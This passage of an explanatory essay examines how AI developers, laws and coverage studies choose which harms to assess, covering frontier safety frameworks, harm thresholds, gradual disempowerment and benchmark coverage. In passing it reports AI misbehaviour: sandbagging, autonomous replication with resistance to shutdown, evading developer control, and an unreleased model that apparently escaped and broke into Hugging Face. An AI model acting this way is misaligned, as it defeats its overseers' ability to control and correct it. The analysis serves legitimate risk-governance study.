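| 3. Worse than expected | Expected a major impact but no substantial risk | A vendor sells the assistant nationwide to improve care |
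| 4. Wilful indifference | Expected harm but did not intend it | The vendor sees skill decline in a pilot and keeps selling |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Intended harm, and were not state actors | A gang makes hospitals dependent, then demands a ransom |
| 6. State weaponisation | Intended harm on behalf of a state | A hostile government does the same before a war |

The tree is exhaustive in a narrow sense, because each answer leads either to another question or to a type. Type 1 covers cases with no single creator whose intentions an assessor could examine. But some questions lack a clear answer. If the vendor's engineers expected clinicians to lose skill but its directors did not, the case could be Type 3 or Type 4. The starting condition is also vague, since an assessor must first decide whether a harm is large enough to be societal and whether AI led to it.

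The headings can also mislead. If a terrorist uses the triage assistant to design a pathogen, the case belongs under Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the vendor expected, although most people would look under criminal weaponisation. The relevant intentions in the tree are those of the AI's creators, and the vendor meant no harm.

The table shows that one harm can fall under all six types. The tree lists every way creators can be responsible for a harm, but it does not list the harms themselves, so an assessor could work through every type without thinking about clinicians' skill. Critch and Russell acknowledge that exhaustiveness does not make a taxonomy useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every harm.

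Their tree is more helpful for choosing a remedy. Wilful indifference calls for outside audits of a company, while diffuse responsibility calls for someone to monitor how systems from many companies interact. In one of their stories about diffuse responsibility, automated firms trade increasingly with one another until they no longer serve human needs. This is one of several gradual routes to catastrophe that researchers have proposed.

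### Release decisions without societal evidence

A developer might object that none of this helps it decide whether to release a model. Weidinger and colleagues concede that societal harms can be measured empirically only after deployment, and that evidence from later impact assessments "arrives too late" to guide development. They also cite Collingridge's dilemma, which is that early evaluation can do more to change a technology, but later evaluation is more accurate. Even a later evaluation may not show which model caused the harm. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its frontier safety framework tracks.

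The best reply is that a developer can release a model in stages. It can give the model to a small share of users, compare them with people who are still waiting, and expand only if the results are acceptable. A simple comparison needs about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations. It needs fewer if researchers survey everyone beforehand, as Velez and colleagues did. This would be a large study for a university, but it would involve only a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

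A health service could randomise the order in which hospitals receive the triage assistant. Every six months, clinicians in all the hospitals would triage a set of practice cases without help. If scores fell only where the assistant was in use, the health service would have evidence of skill loss years before a national failure, and could schedule regular shifts without the assistant.

Weidinger and colleagues point out several weaknesses of staged release. Results from one hospital may not apply to another, and effects in a small pilot can disappear or change when everyone adopts a system. A pilot also exposes some people to the risk it is meant to measure, so staging is a poor way to look for dangerous capabilities that a single user could use to cause a disaster. Staging doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it.

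Developers can also update software after release, so evidence that arrives late is more useful than it would be for a bridge or a dam. But the software's effects on society may be harder to reverse. If hospital staff lose the ability to triage patients without an AI assistant, retraining them may take years, even though the vendor can switch the assistant off in a minute.

Monitoring protects people only if somebody has to act on the results. Weidinger and colleagues consider governments and other outside bodies best placed to evaluate systemic impact, but the developer usually decides whether to expand a release. The outside body and the developer could agree in advance on a result that would stop the next stage of the release, such as a 5 per cent fall in clinicians' unaided scores. Otherwise a regulator could document the decline while the developer kept installing the assistant in more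 hospitals.

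## Assessments built on catastrophic harm

Developers of the most capable AI models decide in advance which test results should hold back a release, but mostly for catastrophic risks. They publish these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. A typical concern is that a model could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid.

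Such events are too rare for anyone to measure how often AI causes them, so companies work backwards from the event to the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, works out the minimum capabilities it would need to do so, and then tests for those capabilities. For the triage assistant, the tests would measure how much laboratory help the underlying model can give someone designing a pathogen.

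OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests models on five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the pathogen. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the results as a lower bound on capability because an attacker may find better ways to use the model.

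Managers still have discretion after a bad result, so these tests are blocking evaluations only if managers treat them that way. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. Google can accept the remaining risk after considering, among other things, whether other companies' models have similar capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safety measures for the whole industry, but the company does not promise to follow all of them alone, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

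### How much harm counts

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, known as SB 53, has a numerical threshold. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
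- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, then amended it in 2026 to follow California's definition.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without such a number, as a risk of significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix suggests areas to consider, including mental health, discrimination and concentration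 of power.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, shows how the company meets the Californian and European legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own decisions, according to OpenAI (2026).

| Document | Size of harm | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
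| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats; no figure | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
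| Google's framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe" risk, with a lower "significant" level in some categories | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | CBRN weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control |
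| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Significant impact that can spread at scale; no figure | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control; others that the developer identifies |

"Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times California's figure. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but too small to be severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. The gap between the thresholds may matter less in practice than it seems, because companies test models for capabilities instead of estimating deaths. A model that could disable one city's hospitals could probably disable many more.

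The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the number. California's statute counts serious injuries, but OpenAI mentions only deaths when it restates the threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework. An incident that paralysed 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statute's threshold. OpenAI's definition could still cover such an incident because it introduces its figures with "including", but an employee who reads only OpenAI's summary could overlook it.

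California's list of conduct excludes some harms whatever their size. The personal-finance assistant that cost a million users $2,000 each would probably fall outside SB 53 even if a court treated the losses as a single incident, because the list covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and escapes from control, but not bad advice. Under the European definition, a developer could treat those losses as a systemic risk. But the developer would first have to think of them, and the experiments on fault trees suggest that people pay more attention to four named risks than to possibilities in an appendix.

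The lists share a history, so their similar categories may not reflect agreement among independent experts. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. A harm that the early frameworks missed could easily be missing from the laws too.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Since April 2025, OpenAI has had an explicit rule for choosing what to track. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with tests before each major release, only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

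A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm. This test excludes vague fears, but also dangers whose causal path nobody has identified yet. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, included a process for finding unknown categories of catastrophic risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version covered only specific threats that someone could name and measure.

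A risk counts as measurable only if there is a test of the model's capabilities whose results closely track the potential for harm. This requirement can exclude a harm for reasons unrelated to its size. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. OpenAI also reasoned that a would-be bomb maker would still need fissile material, however good the model's advice.

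The severity criterion uses the figures in the table. Unlike California, OpenAI does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so small harms can add up. In the earlier example, the triage assistant's errors left six patients a year in one hospital untreated for too long. If 1,000 hospitals used it, that would be 6,000 patients a year. If a third of them died or suffered grave injury, the total would be 2,000 a year, which is arguably enough to meet the criterion.

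Those missed diagnoses would still fail the "net new" criterion. A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in about 2021 and without frontier AI. Tired nurses already missed torn aortas in 2021, and unequal treatment of ethnic groups is much older than AI. The criterion is meant to focus on the dangers AI adds, which is sensible. The fixed date also helps, because if OpenAI compared each new model with last year's models, every step could look small even when the total change since 2021 was large.

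Finally, people must either feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to repair it. Clinicians' gradual loss of skill would probably not qualify, because hospitals could retrain them.

The table applies the criteria to the triage assistant's four failures. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Failure | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
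| Missed diagnoses in 1,000 hospitals | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Worse accuracy for one ethnic group | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes, if a delay kills |
| Nationwide loss of clinicians' skill | Yes | Not by testing the model alone | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, if retraining works |
| Help with designing a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the pathogen meets every criterion. Each criterion is reasonable on its own, but failing any one of them excludes a harm, and OpenAI does not let great severity compensate for poor measurability.

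A capability that fails OpenAI's criteria for tracking can become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies in the hope of developing better tests. The 2025 framework lists five: nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and resists shutdown. All five concern weapons or loss of control, and none covers discrimination, mental health or loss of human skills.

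### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories in its 2023 framework. The company removed it in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria. It pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not explain which criteria persuasion fails.

An assessment built on catastrophic harm might exclude election manipulation for several reasons. A manipulated election has no obvious death toll or price, and propaganda is much older than AI. The harm is also hard to measure, since Velez and colleagues found in experiments that a model's persuasiveness in a test greatly overstated its effect in ordinary use. One reason to include it is that the harm may be irremediable, because a country can't easily rerun an election years later.

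OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other measures OpenAI still uses to address the problem, such as rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations. None of these is a test that a new model has to pass before release.

Experts disagreed about the new framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised its clearer categories and stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told Fortune that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, said that persuasion could be very dangerous for particular people, such as children. Her objection also applies to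 the severity threshold, because requiring thousands of deaths would exclude most harm to individual children even if OpenAI still tracked persuasion.

Five months later, Google made the opposite decision. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google had added "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative said the company had developed new evaluations, some involving human participants. Whether a harm can be measured therefore depends partly on which evaluations a company is willing to build.

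OpenAI then brought manipulation back into its public documents, in the Frontier Governance Framework, because the EU's Code of Practice names it as a systemic risk. OpenAI describes three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which calls for measurable tiers for each named risk.

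OpenAI believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The evidence on persuasion in ordinary use partly supports this. However, a company that monitors for influence operations looks for outsiders who abuse its product, so it could miss a bias in the chatbot itself, such as a tendency to argue for one side in millions of private conversations.

OpenAI's list may soon change again, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments: an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that the company had underestimated what the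 escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 thresholds when it rated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and caused far less than $200 billion in damage. It still helped prompt the rewrite, because a small incident can reveal how a much larger one might happen. A company that sets a high threshold for harm therefore has good reason to record incidents far below it.

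### Scores for coverage and exclusions

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance.

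Two of the criteria concern the choice of harms. One is whether a company covers the risks in research literature and existing taxonomies. The other is whether it documents and justifies its exclusions, for example with published research, transparent threat modelling or the judgement of named outside experts. A company with a short list can still do well on the second if it justifies what it left out.

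OpenAI's removal of persuasion would probably earn only partial credit. The company announced the change and gave reasons, which is better than dropping the category silently, but it did not publish an analysis that would let outsiders check those reasons. Anthropic says it addresses other concerns through its rules for users and its research on societal impacts, and Google refers to its wider responsibility practices. In these statements, both companies explain where other harms should be handled, but not why a particular harm falls below the threshold.

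Scores were low, from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would score only 52 per cent. Almost all the companies failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk, to say which capabilities would make them pause development, and to search systematically for unknown risks. Failing to search for unknown risks matters most when a company's list of risks is short, because the company has no regular way to discover that the list is wrong.

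The scores rate documents, and a company could do more than it publishes, or less. They are also partly out of date. Anthropic has since replaced its policy with a third version, and Google's April 2026 revision added the lower "significant" level, which it calls a Tracked Capability Level, for CBRN weapons and for automated AI research and misalignment. This lets Google notice smaller risks in those two categories but doesn't add any new kind of harm.

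### Gradual routes to catastrophe

Some researchers think that companies could also miss the largest harms. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that each weaken a society's ability to recover from the next. Eventually the society collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

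A simple calculation shows why tests of single models could miss this. Suppose each of 50 AI releases reduces a society's resilience by 2 per cent of what remains, and an assessor objects only to a release that reduces it by at least 10 per cent. Every release passes, but afterwards only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, of the original resilience remains. Real resilience has no such unit, and some releases would increase it, for example by helping engineers to fix insecure software. But whatever the exact numbers, an assessor who compares each model only with the world on its release day will miss the accumulated loss.

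*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism, in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies could ignore a general strike.

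Losses in one area can make it harder to resist losses in another. People with less economic power have less money to influence politics, and a less responsive government may not protect their incomes. If companies and governments each keep replacing people with AI where it is profitable or convenient, the loss of human influence can become irreversible, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its developer.

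Assessors using the current thresholds would probably not register gradual disempowerment. It involves no single incident that would count under Californian law, and the models may be doing what their owners ask. Under OpenAI's criteria, it might qualify as severe, net new and irremediable, and it could also qualify as plausible, since Kulveit and colleagues describe a causal path. The obstacle is measurability, because the danger depends on how institutions use many models and not on what one model can do.

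Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer. One way a model can reach it is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This measures whether an organisation still needs its people, which matters to Kulveit and colleagues. But Anthropic chose the threshold mainly because automated research could make AI progress too fast to control. It plans to respond with better security, monitoring and outside review, which would not help keep people in work or in power in the rest of the economy.

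The EU Code of Practice leaves the most room for gradual harms. A developer looking for further systemic risks could include concentration of power or damage to democratic processes. But it would still have to decide whether one of its own models creates such a risk.

There are reasons to doubt these scenarios. Institutions adapt, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. AI may also give people more influence by making them richer and better informed. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues can say how likely their scenarios are. Even if they are right, a single developer that held back a model might change little, because its customers could buy another.

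These objections are better reasons to choose a different kind of test than to ignore the risk. The chance of an engineered pandemic is also very uncertain, yet companies still test for it. For gradual disempowerment, the useful evidence would come from measurements of whole economies, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, or the share of important decisions in which a person can still overrule a machine. Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring of this kind. A government could respond to the results with taxes or employment law, which no developer can impose.

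### The case for a narrow list

Companies have good reasons to keep their frontier safety frameworks short. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly wanted to identify the critical threats that deserve its most rigorous governance.

Catastrophic harms can justify a great deal of attention even when they are unlikely. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people. If a team of testers reduced the chance of a pandemic with 10 million deaths by one in 10,000, it would save 1,000 lives on average. Few other safety teams could expect to save as many. A pathogen also cannot be recalled once it has begun to spread, whereas a company can withdraw a triage assistant that makes too many mistakes.

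Experts and computing power are also scarce. Few people know enough about dangerous pathogens to judge whether a model's advice would work, and some tests require a laboratory. Constantin reports that one safeguard, OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models, adds about 20 per cent to the computing they need. A company that applied the same precautions to every kind of harm would probably apply them less carefully to the worst ones.

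Scarce resources are a weaker reason to neglect harms that different experts would assess. A statistician who compares a triage assistant's error rates does not take up a virologist's time. Their work would compete only for money and managers' attention.

A better argument for a narrow list is that more tests produce more false alarms. Suppose each evaluation that can block a release wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models, and that these errors are independent. A company would hold back 14 per cent of safe models with three such evaluations and 64 per cent with 20. Managers would soon learn to overrule the results, including the correct ones. This is a strong reason to limit the number of evaluations that can block a release, but not the number of harms a company measures, because the company can respond to other results with a repair, a warning or a smaller release.

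Whether the remaining harms are detected then depends on a company's other processes. *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (Anthropic, April 2025) describes one such process, which complements the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The process covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, as well as effects on individual autonomy. For each, staff consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and for how long, how far the AI contributes to it, and whether they could reduce it. In one example, staff considered how someone might use a model that can operate a computer to commit fraud with banking software.

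This list is much broader than the one in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Clinicians' loss of skill fits under societal effects or autonomy, and the list also covers the triage assistant's missed diagnoses. It avoids OpenAI's all-or-nothing rule, because staff can weigh a small but likely harm against a large but unlikely one.

But Anthropic does not say what level of psychological or economic harm would delay a model, or who could insist on the delay. An employee who found that a model made lonely users more dependent on it could categorize the problem and would have a good reason to report it. The Responsible Scaling Policy would not require Anthropic to publish the finding in a risk report, and Anthropic's managers could still release the model.

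## What counts of tests, model cards and incidents show

If a list of harms influences what assessors look for, their tests should be concentrated in some categories and nearly absent from others. Researchers have investigated this with coverage studies. They first choose a set of existing tests, reports or incidents, such as the tests that large developers cite most often, and then a taxonomy. They label each item with one or more of the taxonomy's categories and count how many items fall in each.

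Suppose researchers studying test coverage collect 1,000 questions that vendors have used to test triage assistants. Of these, 900 ask for medical facts, 90 check urgency ratings, and ten compare the ratings of patients from different ethnic groups. If the researchers sorted the questions under "accuracy" and "discrimination", they would find 99 accuracy questions for every discrimination question. None of the questions concerns clinicians' loss of skill, but the results would not show this because the taxonomy has no heading for it. A coverage study can therefore miss the same harms as the tests it examines.

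### Benchmark questions sorted by the EU's categories

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do) listed in the EU Code of Practice. To choose the benchmarks, they read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, selected five benchmarks that the companies used, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

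Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Prandi and colleagues then tested three language models as labellers and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the whole corpus because its labels were closest to the experts'. The table shows some of the results. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a question can have several labels.

| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
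|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
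| Autonomous AI research and development | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Different versions of the paper report different percentages because they calculate them differently. An earlier version pools all the questions, which gives MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 115,700 questions, 146 times the weight of TruthfulQA, which has 790. The later version calculates the share for each benchmark and averages the six, giving each equal weight. Bias then drops from second place to third, because 96 per cent of the bias questions come from one benchmark, BBQ.

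Both calculations are legitimate, but they depend heavily on the choice of corpus. If Prandi and colleagues had left out BBQ, the pooled share for bias would have been under 2 per cent instead of 29.

The zeros don't depend on the averaging method, but they too reflect which tests were included. Prandi and colleagues left out dedicated tests of dangerous capabilities, including biology tests from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic both use. They also left out coding benchmarks, although a model that automates AI research would need to code well. Companies commission further tests from outside evaluators such as METR, and some frontier safety frameworks require tests of AI self-improvement. The zeros therefore show that a company could not demonstrate compliance using only these six benchmarks, not that nobody tests for loss of control.

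Prandi and colleagues acknowledge the omission and reply that specialised tests, which are often confidential, are not part of any standard system of public accountability. That is a reasonable defence of a study about legal compliance, but it does not justify their stronger statement that there is no standardised way to detect these capabilities. To support that statement, they would need to search the tests they excluded.

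The zeros could also be wrong if Gemini missed relevant questions. It found 76 per cent of the experts' capability labels, but the experts' sample came from the same six benchmarks, so it probably contained no questions on evading oversight and could not show how well Gemini detects them. This is a minor worry, because benchmarks built largely from exam questions are unlikely to contain many tests of self-replication.

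The large counts are harder to trust. Gemini labelled most of MMLU's questions as tests of hallucination, because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. As Prandi and colleagues point out, this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of HLE's 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. HLE consists of very difficult academic questions, so Gemini probably attached the same labels to most of them regardless of their content.

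These labels also feed into the totals for the Code's four named systemic risks. The total for CBRN risks is 3,396 questions, but only 17 concern CBRN weapons, and most of the rest come from the categories for harmful use and lawlessness. The total for harmful manipulation is 88 per cent of the corpus because it includes every question on hallucination or bias, and counts a question twice if it has both labels. Only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone, but a regulator who saw only the 88 per cent figure might conclude that manipulation needs no more tests.

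A set of correctly labelled questions may still be a poor test. Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described most existing evaluations as spot checks that provide some evidence about a risk without covering it. It estimated that building one high-quality set of evaluations can take a small team months. Thirty questions written by virologists to test whether a model can solve real laboratory problems could be more informative than 3,000 taken from biology exams.

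### Published evaluations and the people who run them

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 whole evaluations, rather than individual questions, and found three gaps. Few evaluations covered images, audio or video. Several ethical and social risks had no evaluations. Most evaluators tested the model without considering its users or surroundings. A hospital that wanted to test a telephone triage assistant would therefore find few suitable evaluations, because the assistant would use audio and its safety would depend on how patients and nurses responded.

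Weidinger and colleagues had reported much the same gaps a year earlier. Rauh and Weidinger worked on both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. The earlier paper usefully distinguishes empty categories from those with some entries. If a thorough search finds no evaluation for a risk, assessors have no published method for testing it, but even several evaluations may cover only a small part of a risk.

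Even when a test exists, developers may not use it or publish the results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers had released with their own models and 248 evaluations from outside sources (183 in the first version of the paper). They scored each report or evaluation on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for results with enough detail to interpret. Developers averaged 0.72 and outside evaluators 2.62.

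That difference exaggerates how much better the outside evaluations are. Reuel and colleagues found those evaluations by searching for these seven topics, so they would rarely have found one that ignored all seven, but they included developers' reports whether or not the reports mentioned any of the topics.

The evidence of decline over time is more persuasive, because it compares developers with their own past behaviour. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias evaluations for its early language models but mentioned bias only vaguely for a recent one. Reporting on environmental impact also fell sharply after 2023, which suggests that at least some companies had a workable method and stopped using it.

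Interviews with developers helped explain the gaps. One developer said that their company considered bias but played it down in the current political climate. They also said that evaluations often happen only when they help sell a product, directly affect business results or are compulsory. Toxic content got more attention than most topics, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because companies fear for their reputations. So a developer can list a harm that has a known test and still not report on it for commercial reasons.

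*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) sorts 519 evaluations by who ran and funded them. Developers cite these evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports they publish with their most capable models. They ran about 350 of the evaluations (68 per cent) themselves. The same few outside organisations appear in the system cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

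If one outside organisation tests models for four companies and has no test for a particular harm, all four system cards could lack results for that harm. The researchers sorted evaluations by organisation and not by type of harm, so the study's results show how concentrated the testing is but not which harms the evaluators omit.

### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

Coverage studies can also compare what different groups worry about. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, started with 461,181 model cards, the documents that developers attach to models on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 (14 per cent) had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's default text in place.

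After removing copies, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with original content on risks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into the seven domains of the MIT repository's taxonomy. They then compared the risks developers named with the 967 in the repository at the time, which come from researchers' frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports.

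| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | } about 40% together | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | } | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
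| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers say very little about malicious use relative to its share of incidents, especially about fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which alone make up 15 per cent of incidents. They also under-represent privacy and security. Researchers under-represent malicious use slightly and misinformation by about half. They give much more space than developers or the news to slow harms such as growing inequality and loss of human agency. The nationwide loss of clinicians' skill is therefore more likely to appear in a researcher's framework than in a vendor's model card.

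Rao and colleagues call the shortage of malicious uses in model cards a blind spot, and they are probably partly right. One developer listed the risk that a video model "outputs realistic faces" without mentioning what a fraudster could do with them. But the model cards and the incidents describe different products. Many models on Hugging Face are small tools for tasks such as sorting text, which would be of little use to a criminal, while the incidents include driverless cars, warehouse robots and deepfake videos. A fairer test would compare each model's card with the harms people later caused with that model.

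The developers' percentages also give a lot of weight to repetition. For this comparison, Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates, and each distinct mention appears about ten times on average. Developers often adapt an existing model and copy its card. If the original card warned about bias, thousands of later cards could repeat the warning without anyone having thought about bias again.

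The choice of taxonomy changed the results too. Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks using the older taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which has no category for failures of the AI system itself. Many risks then had no obvious place, and GPT-4o put them under "representation and toxicity". That category's share was more than 62 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the equivalent domain in the MIT taxonomy. Many developers were describing ordinary technical faults, but the older taxonomy would make them seem preoccupied with offensive and discriminatory output.

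### Two research literatures

Researchers are divided over which harms to study. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so the safety papers came from an existing collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

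Some risks appeared almost only in one field. Ethics researchers wrote about people who cannot appeal against an automated decision, companies that use algorithms to manage their workers, and developers who collect data without consent. Safety researchers wrote about outsiders who tamper with an AI system's reward signals, and about AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another. This split roughly matches the one between the rights-based and catastrophic families, although the ethics papers also cover harms to society and the environment. Someone who took a list of harms for the triage assistant from the ethics papers would probably ask how patients can complain about a wrong rating, while someone who used the safety papers would be more likely to ask how the system behaves under attack.

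The fields also share several concerns, including poor benchmarks, weak governance and, increasingly, malicious use. But they can test for the same concern in different ways. For example, both study the risk that nobody understands how an AI system reaches its decisions. Ethics researchers often ask whether an explanation helps the person the decision affects, while safety researchers look inside the model for ways to monitor and control it. A hospital could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

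Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 95.4 per cent of the ethics and safety papers as not engaging with the other field, including papers that mention it only in passing. The figure would be lower if they had counted passing mentions as engagement, because a quarter of ethics papers and 40 per cent of safety papers refer to the other field at least once. Fields with separate concerns have little need to cite each other, so the lack of engagement is a problem mainly where their concerns overlap. For example, a company that has separate teams test a model for dangerous capabilities and for unequal treatment may never check whether a safeguard against misuse blocks legitimate questions from one group of patients more than another.

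### How far labellers agree

All these counts rest on judgements about which label fits. Researchers usually check the judgements by having two people, or a person and a model, label the same items. They often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at the same overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement.

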